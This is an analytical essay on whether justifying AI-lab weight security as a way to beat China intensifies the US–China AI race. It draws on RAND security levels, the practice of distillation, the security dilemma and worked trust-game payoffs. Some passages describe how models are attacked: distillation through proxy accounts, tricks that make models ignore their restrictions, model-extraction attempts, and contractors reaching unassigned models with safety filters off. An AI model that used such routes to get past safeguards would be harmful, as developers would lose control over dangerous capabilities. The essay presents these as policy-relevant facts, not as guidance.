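# Whether securing AI labs in the name of winning a race worsens the US–China AI race

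## What is being protected, and what it means to call it a race

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and American officials often describe the rivalry between them as a race, though the rivalry is older than that description. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, found a good deal of continuity in American policy across the first Trump, Biden and second Trump administrations. Successive administrations restricted China's access to advanced chips but kept some channel open to Beijing. The researchers thought the most notable change was in the framing. The second Trump administration avoided the word "safety", and Vice President JD Vance declared that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety".

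Few people on any side oppose stopping spies and criminals from stealing American companies' AI models, but companies and officials often defend this protection as part of beating China. Critics think this justification does damage because it will make China trust less and speed up its own work. Some of their opponents answer that no agreement to limit dangerous AI could hold while anyone can steal the models. Others think competitive talk does no harm, or even gives Washington something to bargain with. Judging between these views requires knowing what a thief would take.

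### Weights, and why one copy matters

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. Most of the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well, so whatever the model has learned ends up in them. The developer stores the weights as files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model without having trained it.

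According to a report by RAND (2024), an American research organisation, producing a model's weights takes enormous computing power, training data and a stock of engineering improvements. The reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use a stolen copy, a thief needs only the model's architecture, or structural plan, and computers to run it on. He might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights, and RAND put the cost of running the model below half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. The stolen copy would not include the monitoring and filters that the developer runs on its own servers.

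The developer also cannot take the copy back. By 2024, RAND had counted one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly. It cited press accounts of a Meta model leaking in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

The value of a stolen model depends on who steals it. A terrorist group that wants help with a single attack may need only one running copy. A state that wants to use the model across its economy and military is limited by how many copies its chips can run, so a stolen model's value to China depends partly on American restrictions on selling it chips.

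RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to guard than a lab's other secrets. The files run to terabytes, so a security team has some chance of noticing if someone copies them out, whereas an engineer can simply remember an architecture. In a later report, RAND extended its scheme to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress. It judged these far harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. They could leak even if the weights were perfectly secure.

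Securing model weights also makes sense only for models that a developer keeps private. As RAND noted, there is no point in guarding particular copies of a file that anyone can download. Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their models, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found such models already in wide use across the American economy. The dispute is therefore mostly about secrets held by American companies, and American officials worry chiefly about theft by China.

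### Copying the file and copying the answers

Officials also use "steal" to describe distillation, in which a company asks a rival's model a great many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The company gets access as a customer, perhaps under a false name, and never obtains the rival's weights.

Distillation is ordinary practice in AI research, and even the American security agencies that object most strongly to the Chinese use of it call the technique legitimate. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI complained that six Chinese companies had distilled American models on a vast scale, through grey-market proxies and shared subscriptions, in breach of the American companies' terms of use. A distilled model is also inferior to a stolen copy of the original. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that models made by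 unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Asia Times reported.

On the same day, in a post that MeriTalk quoted, Kratsios described these campaigns as an effort "to steal American AI". The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) was even less precise. It described foreigners "cracking into" American networks, which suggests a break-in, whereas Kratsios had written of proxy accounts and tricks for getting a model to ignore its restrictions.

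The boundary is blurred in places. RAND itself listed distillation among its 38 ways of going after weights, alongside model extraction, in which an attacker tries to calculate the weights themselves from a model's answers. Researchers had already recovered one component of several OpenAI models this way, using the access any customer has. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about whether anyone could extract a whole model, with opinions ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

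Still, theft of a model's weights and distillation call for different defences. Securing the weights does not stop a customer from training another model on the answers. Against distillation, the agencies advised companies to watch for odd patterns of use and to alter their answers subtly for accounts they suspect. An incident at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, shows the difference between having access to a model and having its weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors exploited a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The path stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic closed it on the day it confirmed the problem, which ended the contractors' access because nobody had taken any weights.

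It follows that Chinese anger over accusations of distillation is poor evidence of how China regards locks on weights.

### How strong the lock is

RAND's 2024 report also introduced the security scale that the field commonly uses. After interviewing about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, RAND researchers defined five levels, each by the attacker that a system at that level should be able to stop.

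| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted "spray and pray" attacks | Multifactor login, basic access control |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Storage of weights on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, disloyal employees | Narrow software interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme |
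| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts agreed fairly well about the bottom of the scale but disagreed about the top. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to keep out anyone, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder a major state that prioritized the theft.

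More than two years later the scale is still in use, but it is hard to find out where any laboratory stands on it. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, said the levels are "not publicly stated anywhere" and offered her own estimate. Anthropic describes its security more fully than most, though it claims no RAND level. In the October 2026 version of its safety roadmap, its goal is to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", which leaves room for some attackers to succeed, and it says it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. It aims to complete a major hardening of its internal systems by July 2027. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two, but by October it had built a prototype, though without matching physical security,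 and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary safety rules, recommends SL4 for the whole industry, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He complained that a company should be trying very hard to do at least what it thinks everyone should be made to do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes encryption of the weights and approval by several people, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, along with general commercial standards such as ISO 27001, which do not translate into RAND's levels. A first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, for the top of the scale, appeared only in May 2026. This suggests that a determined Chinese operation against a leading American laboratory would have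 a fair chance of success, though nobody outside the laboratories and the intelligence services can know.

### Two reasons for the same lock

In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI in the armed forces and intelligence services. It orders officials to help willing companies secure "America's most cutting-edge AI technologies" by sharing threat intelligence, helping to vet staff and strengthening the physical and cyber security of data centres. Trump gave the purpose of the whole directive as "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". He named no country but referred to "strategic competitors", a phrase that in Washington usually means China.

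A month earlier, while American and Chinese delegations were meeting in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had given a different reason for keeping models under control. Semafor quoted him as saying the two governments would work on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Bessent did not mention weights, and such practices might deal with access as well as theft. But a government that wanted to keep terrorists away from a model would have to start by protecting its weights, and much of that work would match what Trump ordered.

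Trump's reason is race framing, which justifies a measure as a way to beat a rival country. Bessent's is shared-threat framing, which justifies the measure by a danger that both countries face. The lock can also be defended without either framing. In its proposals for AI legislation, Anthropic (2026) counts the unauthorised copying of a model's weights as a "Critical Safety Incident", whoever does it.

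The reasons for securing labs call for somewhat different levels of security. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and well-funded terrorists, so it would be enough if Washington feared only them. A company that pays for SL4 or SL5 is preparing for a state, whatever it tells the public, and Beijing can draw conclusions from that. Those conclusions would be uncertain, though, because China is not the only state that hacks (RAND cited an allegation that North Korea spends between a tenth and a fifth of its military budget on cyber operations), and because terrorists might get a model from a careless government that had stolen it first.

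The worry about race framing rests on the security dilemma, an idea in international relations that the political scientist John Herz named in 1950. When one state takes steps for its own safety, another that cannot be sure of its motives feels less safe and responds in kind. Both may end up worse off although neither wished the other harm. Robert Jervis later argued that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Securing an AI lab looks clearly defensive, but it protects a technology that both countries' armed forces want, and a government that speaks of "decisive" advantage invites its rival to see the security as part of a build-up.

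### Lock, reason and package

Disputes about this tend not to separate the security measures from the reason officials give for them or from the other policies packaged with them. Kratsios's April memorandum offered American companies help in defending against distillation and also promised to explore ways of holding foreign actors accountable. The day before, a House committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which, despite its name, is about extraction through queries. The bill combines information-sharing and best practices with sanctions. Officials would decide whether to put offending companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that face export restrictions, and the president could block their property. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* welcomes the combination, arguing that sanctions the president may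 withhold are a source of leverage. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* would go further and tie the response to China's access to advanced chips. NSPM-11 combines help for laboratories with orders to speed up the military use of AI.

If Beijing responds to a document of this kind by giving more money to its chip industry, the threat of sanctions, the military programme or the word "adversaries" could explain the response, and the security measures may have played no part. A friendly response can also be hard to attribute. Bessent's remark came at a summit, so a friendly Chinese response to it might be a response to the summit.

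The narrow question is therefore whether China would act differently if only the stated reason for securing American labs changed. For example, every leading American laboratory could be secured to SL4 with the stated aim of keeping dangerous models away from terrorists instead of beating China, while the chip controls, sanctions and military programmes stayed the same. China might then spend less, move more slowly, hide less of its own work or become more willing to negotiate. It might also not change its behaviour at all.

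Nobody can run that experiment, and governments usually give more than one reason at a time. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Bessent called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China, in the same television interview in which he spoke of non-state actors. A Chinese official watching the interview would have heard both framings.

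## The case that race framing feeds the race

Anyone who thinks race framing does harm has to explain why that Chinese official would take Bessent's remark about keeping the lead more seriously than his remark about non-state actors. Even before chatbots made AI a major political issue, *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) treated talk of a race as a risk separate from the race itself. Later writers' work yields an argument with three parts. First, when Americans justify their measures as ways to beat China, they tell Beijing that they mean it harm. Second, they make it politically damaging, in both Washington and Beijing, to be seen cooperating. Third, by insisting that whoever comes first will dominate everyone else, they persuade Chinese leaders that China must hurry.

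### How defence comes to look like attack

This argument draws on Robert Jervis's spiral model, one of two accounts of how rivals come into conflict that he contrasted in 1976. The model starts from the security dilemma and adds a misreading that keeps it going. The government that takes the first precaution knows that it meant no harm and assumes that its rival knows this too. When the rival arms in response, the government concludes that the rival must be planning something and takes further precautions. Both governments act defensively throughout, but each grows surer that the other is an aggressor.

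Jervis's other account, the deterrence model, describes a rival that really wants to expand. Such a rival takes restraint for weakness, so reassuring it makes matters worse. The two models recommend opposite policies, and a government has to choose between them without knowing for certain which kind of rival it faces. Critics of race framing mostly assume a spiral. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes one in which China feels more pressure to speed up as Western companies and officials increasingly treat AI as a contest with a single winner, and the West then feels more justified in its alarm as China speeds up.

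A spiral usually starts with an action, such as building a fleet. Words matter most when the action is ambiguous, and securing an AI lab is ambiguous because a country would take the same measures to prevent theft as to hide a weapon. An observer in Beijing who sees an American company isolating its networks and vetting its staff has to guess the purpose. If American officials announce that they want a decisive advantage over their adversaries, they lead the observer to assume the purpose is to hide a weapon. This seems to me the best reason to think that the stated justification could matter even when the security measures stay the same.

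### What Beijing hears

Werner observes that AI companies aim their warnings about China at officials in Washington, but that Beijing hears them too. For example, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and he imagined the result as an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed that year, so the comparison is unlikely to reassure China's Communist government. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) cite the passage as an example of how American advocates give China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security.

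Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed offering China a deal only once an American victory was plain. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his prediction that by then "They'll know they won't win". He would promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and Amodei's coalition would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy. Both proposals offer terms to the losing side. Official language is blunter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a 2024 congressional commission's call for a crash programme, modelled on the one that built the atomic bomb, to acquire AI that matches people at most mental work.

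A well-informed Chinese analyst might discount much of this as salesmanship. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, describes a full-page newspaper advertisement, "America Must Win the AI War", from the head of Scale AI, a company with a $249 million Pentagon deal. It also reports that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the administration's AI plan and invoked it in support of every proposal. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched a vast secret project and that his company needed billions to keep up. One official later concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch", and a Chinese official could presumably conclude the same.

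He can less easily discount what Washington does. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, at great expense to its own chip companies. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened the controls, for instance by allowing some exports of Nvidia's H200 chips. Even so, the wording of a speech is a much weaker signal than an export ban. The Chinese reactions Werner lists, including limits on gallium and germanium exports and a $47.5 billion chip fund, are reactions to tariffs and chip controls.

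I therefore doubt that race framing teaches Beijing much about American hostility in general, since Beijing already has better evidence of that. It is more plausible that the framing affects how Beijing interprets a measure that is ambiguous by itself, such as tighter lab security.

### The price of being seen to talk

The evidence that race framing makes cooperation politically risky is mostly anecdotal but comes from both countries. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation on regulating AI. Conservatives criticised him for "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials", Liu reports, and the head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, said that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign. Bessent wrote that the real threat to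 AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard.

Yet the following week the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Bessent in the lead, and by May he was describing their joint work on best practices. Talking to the Chinese hurt a senator politically but evidently did not hurt Bessent, so the people best placed to negotiate may face the least political risk.

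Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. At one meeting, according to Liu, a Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails. An official who proposes limits on Chinese AI has to explain to colleagues why China should restrain itself when the United States has declared that it is racing. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, finds this logic at work in both countries and thinks it has reduced international coordination to "toothless declarations of principle".

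One remark at one conference, passed on by two people, is weak evidence for a claim about Chinese politics, and a Chinese advocate of guardrails has his own reasons for wanting Washington to soften its language. Unlike most of the evidence, though, the remark was a complaint about how the Americans had described their policy. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, an essay for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke say that the winner-takes-all story "hamstrings prospects for global cooperation on AI". But the obstacles they list are mostly actions: governments left Chinese institutions out of the international network of AI safety institutes, and the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List. Both obstacles would remain if American politicians stopped using the word "race".

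### Persuading Beijing to hurry

Even if Chinese leaders thought the United States thoroughly hostile, they might see no need to rush towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, unless they also believed that getting there first would be decisive. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three "doctrines". Under the dominance doctrine, the first country to build superintelligence can neutralise its rivals' defences and rule unopposed. Under the extinction doctrine, nobody will be able to control such a system, so the winner perishes with the rest. Under the replacement doctrine, AI will take over a great deal of human work without upsetting the balance of power. Only the dominance doctrine gives a government much reason to race whatever the risks.

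Critics fear that Americans will persuade Beijing to accept the dominance doctrine. Werner argues that if Chinese leaders believed falling behind meant permanent subjugation, and saw it as a second "century of humiliation", they would have two sensible responses. They could do everything possible to catch up, including stealing weights, or try to stop the technology altogether by cutting off the supply of advanced chips, most of which come from Taiwan. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst writing in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, also thinks Taiwan is the most likely place for such a fear to turn into war. He believes that officials in Beijing know of the dominance argument but have probably not thought it through.

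Triolo calls the race "a self-fulfilling prophecy", as does Verity Harding, formerly head of policy at DeepMind, who is quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. That description fits only if the prophecy was false when Americans first made it. To argue that it was, Rendall and colleagues rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

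These two claims are in some tension. Americans have been warning of a race with China since about 2017. The more successfully Ó hÉigeartaigh shows that Beijing has paid the dominance story little attention, the less reason there is to think that repeating it will change Beijing's mind. He could fairly reply that nobody needed to take superintelligence seriously in 2017, and that the same words may have more effect now that AI is more capable. But then improvements in AI would explain part of any Chinese acceleration. These essays offer little evidence of how Chinese policy has responded to American words and actions.

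The mechanism also makes it harder to fix the problem by changing the stated reason for securing labs. An American official who says that terrorists could use a model to make a biological weapon is also telling Beijing that the model is very powerful. Citing a shared threat avoids insulting China, but it can still draw attention to the model's power.

### Katzke and Futerman's trust game

Katzke and Futerman make the argument more precise. They provisionally accept racing advocates' assumptions that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that these assumptions imply a race would be disastrous. A nuclear-armed rival that saw itself about to lose might attack first. The developers might lose control of a system that, on these assumptions, could defeat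 any army. If they kept control, the few people running it could overthrow their own constitution. A government that understood these dangers would prefer that nobody build superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman say that the race to superintelligence is a trust game (they call it a "trust dilemma", and game theorists also call it a stag hunt). Many people who accept that a race is dangerous still think it inevitable because they take it for a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would be better off holding back. In a trust game, each side's best reply to restraint is restraint, so it races only if it expects the other to race. The game has two stable outcomes, one in which both hold back and one in which both race, and both sides prefer the first. Which one they reach depends on how confident each side is that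 the other will hold back.

An example shows how race framing could tip the balance. Its numbers are invented and measure how good each outcome is for China.

| | United States restrains | United States races |
|---|---|---|
| **China restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **China races** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability Chinese leaders assign to the United States restraining itself. Restraint is then worth 4*p* to them on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3.

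Suppose Beijing puts the chance of American restraint at 0.75. Holding back is worth 3 and racing 2.75, so China holds back. Now suppose speeches about dominance lower that estimate to 0.60. Holding back is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so China races, even though its leaders' preferences haven't changed and they would still like mutual restraint best. If Washington faces the same payoffs and sees China start to race, its own estimate of Chinese restraint falls and it races too, which is the spiral Jervis described.

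However, the result depends heavily on the payoffs. The required confidence is high when restraining alone is much worse than a mutual race, and low when mutual restraint is much better than racing alone. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the game with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraining alone, if their table is read in the order that fits their text. Restraint is then the better choice whenever *p* exceeds 1/9. Katzke and Futerman welcome this because the more dangerous the race is, the less confidence governments need, so verification "could be far from perfect" and still work.

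This result is awkward for critics of race framing. With a threshold of 1/9, a fall from 0.75 to 0.60 changes nothing. If both governments fully grasped how dangerous superintelligence was, harsh words from American officials would hardly matter.

But Katzke and Futerman also give a second example, with a very different threshold. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. A government intent on survival would go ahead. It would hold back only if it were at least 90 per cent sure that China would do the same. Katzke and Futerman then add the risks of war and of upheaval at home, which lower the confidence needed to hold back. If the total risk of going ahead were 30 per cent, for instance, 70 per cent confidence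 would be enough. Nobody knows these probabilities, so nobody knows whether the two governments are near the point at which a change in tone would matter.

Race framing might also change the payoffs themselves, and on this account the dominance doctrine does more damage than hostility alone. In the table, restraining alone is worth 0 to China. If Americans convince Beijing that the loser will be dominated forever, that payoff might fall to −2, raising the required confidence from 2/3 to 4/5. China would then race at *p* = 0.75 even though it trusted the United States no less than before. If Beijing also came to value winning alone above mutual restraint, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would help in a single round.

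Fear of uncontrolled AI can instead encourage cooperation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a formal study of when self-interest would lead countries to a moratorium, links a higher perceived cost of uncontrolled AI to more room for cooperation. It argues from expert statements, government actions and opinion surveys that this perceived cost has been rising. In the table, such a fear might reduce the value of racing alone from 3 to 2, and 50 per cent confidence would then be enough.

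Whether superintelligence is a trust game is disputed. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, classes races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In its autonomous weapons scenario, each side gains a decisive edge if it accelerates while the other keeps to its limits. A RAND paper's title also describes the race to human-level AI as a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement is over whether a government would rather win alone or have nobody race. Katzke and Futerman's answer depends on governments seeing the dangers as the two of them do, but Rendall and colleagues suspect that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

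### A close race and a wide one

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that whether the United States should race depends on the size of its lead. They were writing after the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model that matched some recent American ones, and many in Washington had concluded that the country must race harder. They compare the contest to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts at mile 9.5 against an opponent at mile 0 may as well run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to call off the race.

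They recognize that an AI race has no finishing line and that each step ahead may be worth more than the last, an effect they call "momentum". They argue that this strengthens their case, because a country far ahead gains a great deal from going further, whereas level rivals gain little from extra effort and can easily match each other's spending. I am less sure. If small leads grow into large ones, a small lead is most valuable when the rivals are tied, and each side has reason to fear that the other will get it first.

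Calling off the race also assumes that both countries will stop, which raises the same trust problem. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory under American and Chinese chief executives, kept at the frontier so that neither country has much to fear from the other's private efforts. They cite New START, a treaty under which the United States and Russia checked each other's nuclear arsenals, as a precedent for the openness this would require, but concede that its checks broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine.

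### How much of this applies to the lock

Almost all of these arguments are about the race as a whole. Goldstein and Salib do not discuss the security of model weights. Werner does, and although she is a leading critic of race framing, she gives a race reason for securing them, calling it "the most critical factor for maintaining the U.S. AI advantage". She says she too thinks AI is too powerful to let a rival lead in it, and she objects to the way companies exploit that belief. She also doubts that a private company could fully protect its weights even with government help, and suggests that if theft looked likely and unpreventable, Washington might become more willing to cooperate.

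Katzke and Futerman raise a harder problem. If China can steal from an American superintelligence project, it will keep pace with little effort and the project will defeat its own purpose. If China cannot steal from it, it may turn to force. On this view, effective security itself creates the danger, and changing the rhetoric would not remove it. Goldstein and Salib's reasoning leads to a similar conclusion, since good security helps to keep a lead wide and a wide lead makes racing worthwhile. Both conclusions assume that superintelligence is close and would be decisive. A Chinese government with its own laboratories has no reason to go to war because it cannot steal a model that is merely very useful.

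Triolo wants companies to publish their weights, and eventually wants a wholly open industry, so that governments need not guess how close their rivals are. Publishing the weights would end the dispute over how to justify securing them. It would also give them to terrorists, and he concedes that the early advocates of controls "may have been rightly concerned" about terrorists.

Rendall and colleagues warn that racing encourages secrecy, which deprives public debate of information and makes joint safety research harder. This warning applies only partly to weight security, because a company can protect a model's files and still publish its safety research. Weight security leads to the secrecy they describe when officials also use it to justify hiding the research, and officials are more likely to do that if they believe all of a lab's knowledge gives an advantage in the race.

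The point about ambiguity and, in modified form, the point about political consequences apply best to lab security. A Chinese official can publicly endorse keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, but not keeping them away from China. When Washington cites only the race to justify security measures that would serve both purposes, it gives up support it might have had without conceding anything. The claim that fear will make Beijing speed up applies least well, because better security takes away nothing China already has, unless its labs had been counting on theft.

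Race framing may also weaken security itself. Strict security is expensive and inconvenient. Katzke and Futerman think that isolated networks and intense surveillance could deter talented researchers from joining a project. Rendall and colleagues expect competitors who believe that everything depends on arriving first to cut corners on safety, and there is no obvious reason they would treat security differently. Lab managers who believe this always have an excuse to postpone security work until after the next model.

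## The case that secure weights must come before any agreement

If labs do put off security work, diplomacy may suffer too. Some of the strongest supporters of a treaty on dangerous AI also want companies to secure their weights, and they have no interest in beating China. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that AI far beyond human ability would probably wipe out humanity if anyone built it soon. Their paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) favours an internationally agreed halt and warns that the theft of weights would "complicate global coordination". Someone who agrees with them would support securing the labs even if a politician did it for a bad reason, such as winning a race.

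The argument that secure weights must come before any agreement combines three claims. Limits on training mean little if somebody can steal a trained model. The leading country cannot risk slowing down if others can catch up by copying its models. And no government will admit foreign inspectors who might steal its secrets.

### Limits on training and stolen models

Most proposed agreements work by controlling chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and governments can count, track and inspect chips in those numbers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals and finds that enforcement has three jobs: stopping monitored data centres from breaking the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding chips that a party has hidden.

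Someone who steals a finished model skips the training that monitoring is meant to detect, and needs far fewer chips to run the model than to train it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that monitoring inference, the running of a finished model, requires knowing about every copy. One approach they find promising is to keep the weights inside a few buildings and watch those buildings closely. They therefore list strong weight security among the measures that governments must start early, adding that it "may be the only chance to monitor inference".

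Koopmanschap and Barten do not discuss theft, but their results suggest that a thief would be hard to find afterwards. As the number of chips needed for a violation shrinks, the search for hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail. Satellites reliably spot data centres above about ten megawatts, which is roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has located the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, although it can trace 15.7 million of them to an owner. Nobody knows whether these methods would work on a single rack of servers, which might be all a thief needed.

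How much damage theft would do depends on the agreement. Ordinarily a stolen model goes out of date as the labs train better ones. Under a halt on training, it would stay among the best for as long as the halt lasted, so theft threatens the most ambitious agreements most. A more modest rule, such as a duty to test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them widely, would lose only some of its value if a model were stolen.

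The danger is also still largely hypothetical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, though RAND had earlier counted one or two leaks. A theft by a competent spy would not appear in the public record.

### A lead that nobody can copy

When an interviewer asked Vice President Vance about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) quotes his answer to show why a pause would need verification. Poor security adds another risk, because China could pause its own training and steal the American model in the meantime. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, theft could wipe out years of technological advantage and make racing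 worse. MIRI's governance team responds to a similar objection to its proposed halt, that countries will not give up a lead only to be overtaken by less careful ones. It argues that a coalition controlling the advanced chips, the factories and the cloud services could deter holdouts, so not every country would have to join.

A secure lead gives the leader time for caution, which it can use without signing anything. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that if export controls and very strong security preserved the American lead, Washington could regulate frontier AI at home, at least for a while, without an international agreement. Security may therefore be a substitute for a treaty as easily as a step toward one, and a Chinese official could reasonably suspect that Washington prefers the substitute.

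Securing model weights might even encourage racing, because it helps to keep a lead wide, as Goldstein and Salib's reasoning implied. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, adds that losing is less terrible for a country that can steal the winner's model. Better security makes that theft harder, which gives the likely loser more reason to race too. The post presents this only as a plausible side effect and does not claim that it outweighs the benefits.

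### The trust game with theft added

The invented payoffs from the earlier trust game can show how these effects combine. China got 4 from mutual restraint, 3 from racing alone, 2 from a mutual race and 0 from restraining alone, so it held back if it was at least two-thirds sure that the United States would too.

Now let *t* be the chance that somebody steals a finished model and wrecks the agreement, leaving a country that kept its word no better off than if it had held back alone. If both sides hold back, China now expects 4(1 − *t*) instead of 4. With *p* as its confidence in American restraint, holding back is the better choice when 4*p*(1 − *t*) ≥ 2 + *p*, which means

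*p* ≥ 2/(3 − 4*t*).

If security is poor, say *t* = 0.15, China needs to be 83 per cent confident to hold back. If security is good, say *t* = 0.05, it needs to be 71 per cent confident. Suppose its confidence is 75 per cent. Under poor security, restraint is worth 2.55 and racing 2.75, so China races. Under good security, restraint is worth 2.85, so China holds back. Better security can therefore make an agreement sensible for China even if its confidence stays the same.

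Suppose, though, that American officials present the new security measures as a way to beat China, and that China's confidence drops from 0.75 to 0.70. Restraint is then worth 2.66 to China and racing 2.70, so China races even though the measures cut the risk of theft by two-thirds.

Under the formula, secure weights are a precondition for an agreement when *t* is above one quarter, because the required confidence then exceeds 1 and no amount of trust is enough. Below one quarter, a government can make up for weaker security with more trust, or for less trust with stronger security, so neither has to come first.

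Theft also affects a country that races. If China races alone, there is some chance that others copy its model and reduce its payoff from 3 to 2, the payoff of a mutual race. For simplicity, let that chance also be *t*, as if both countries' labs were equally secure. Racing is then worth 2 + *p*(1 − *t*), and the threshold becomes 2/(3 − 3*t*), or 0.78 with poor security and 0.70 with good. At *p* = 0.75, China still changes its mind when security improves. At 0.70, it falls just short of the exact threshold of 0.702, so in this version the framing does barely enough damage to stop China from changing its mind.

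The forum post argued that losing the race hurts a country less if it can steal the winner's model. The table also covers a case in which China holds back alone but has probability *t* of copying the American model, which would give it 2 instead of 0. In the table's last case, theft only passes models between the two rivals and never wrecks an agreement.

| What theft does | Confidence needed at *t* = 0.15 | Confidence needed at *t* = 0.05 |
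|---|---|---|
| Wrecks an agreement | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Also erodes a lone racer's lead | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Also lets the country left behind catch up | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Erodes leads and lets the loser catch up, but wrecks no agreement | 0.60 | 0.64 |

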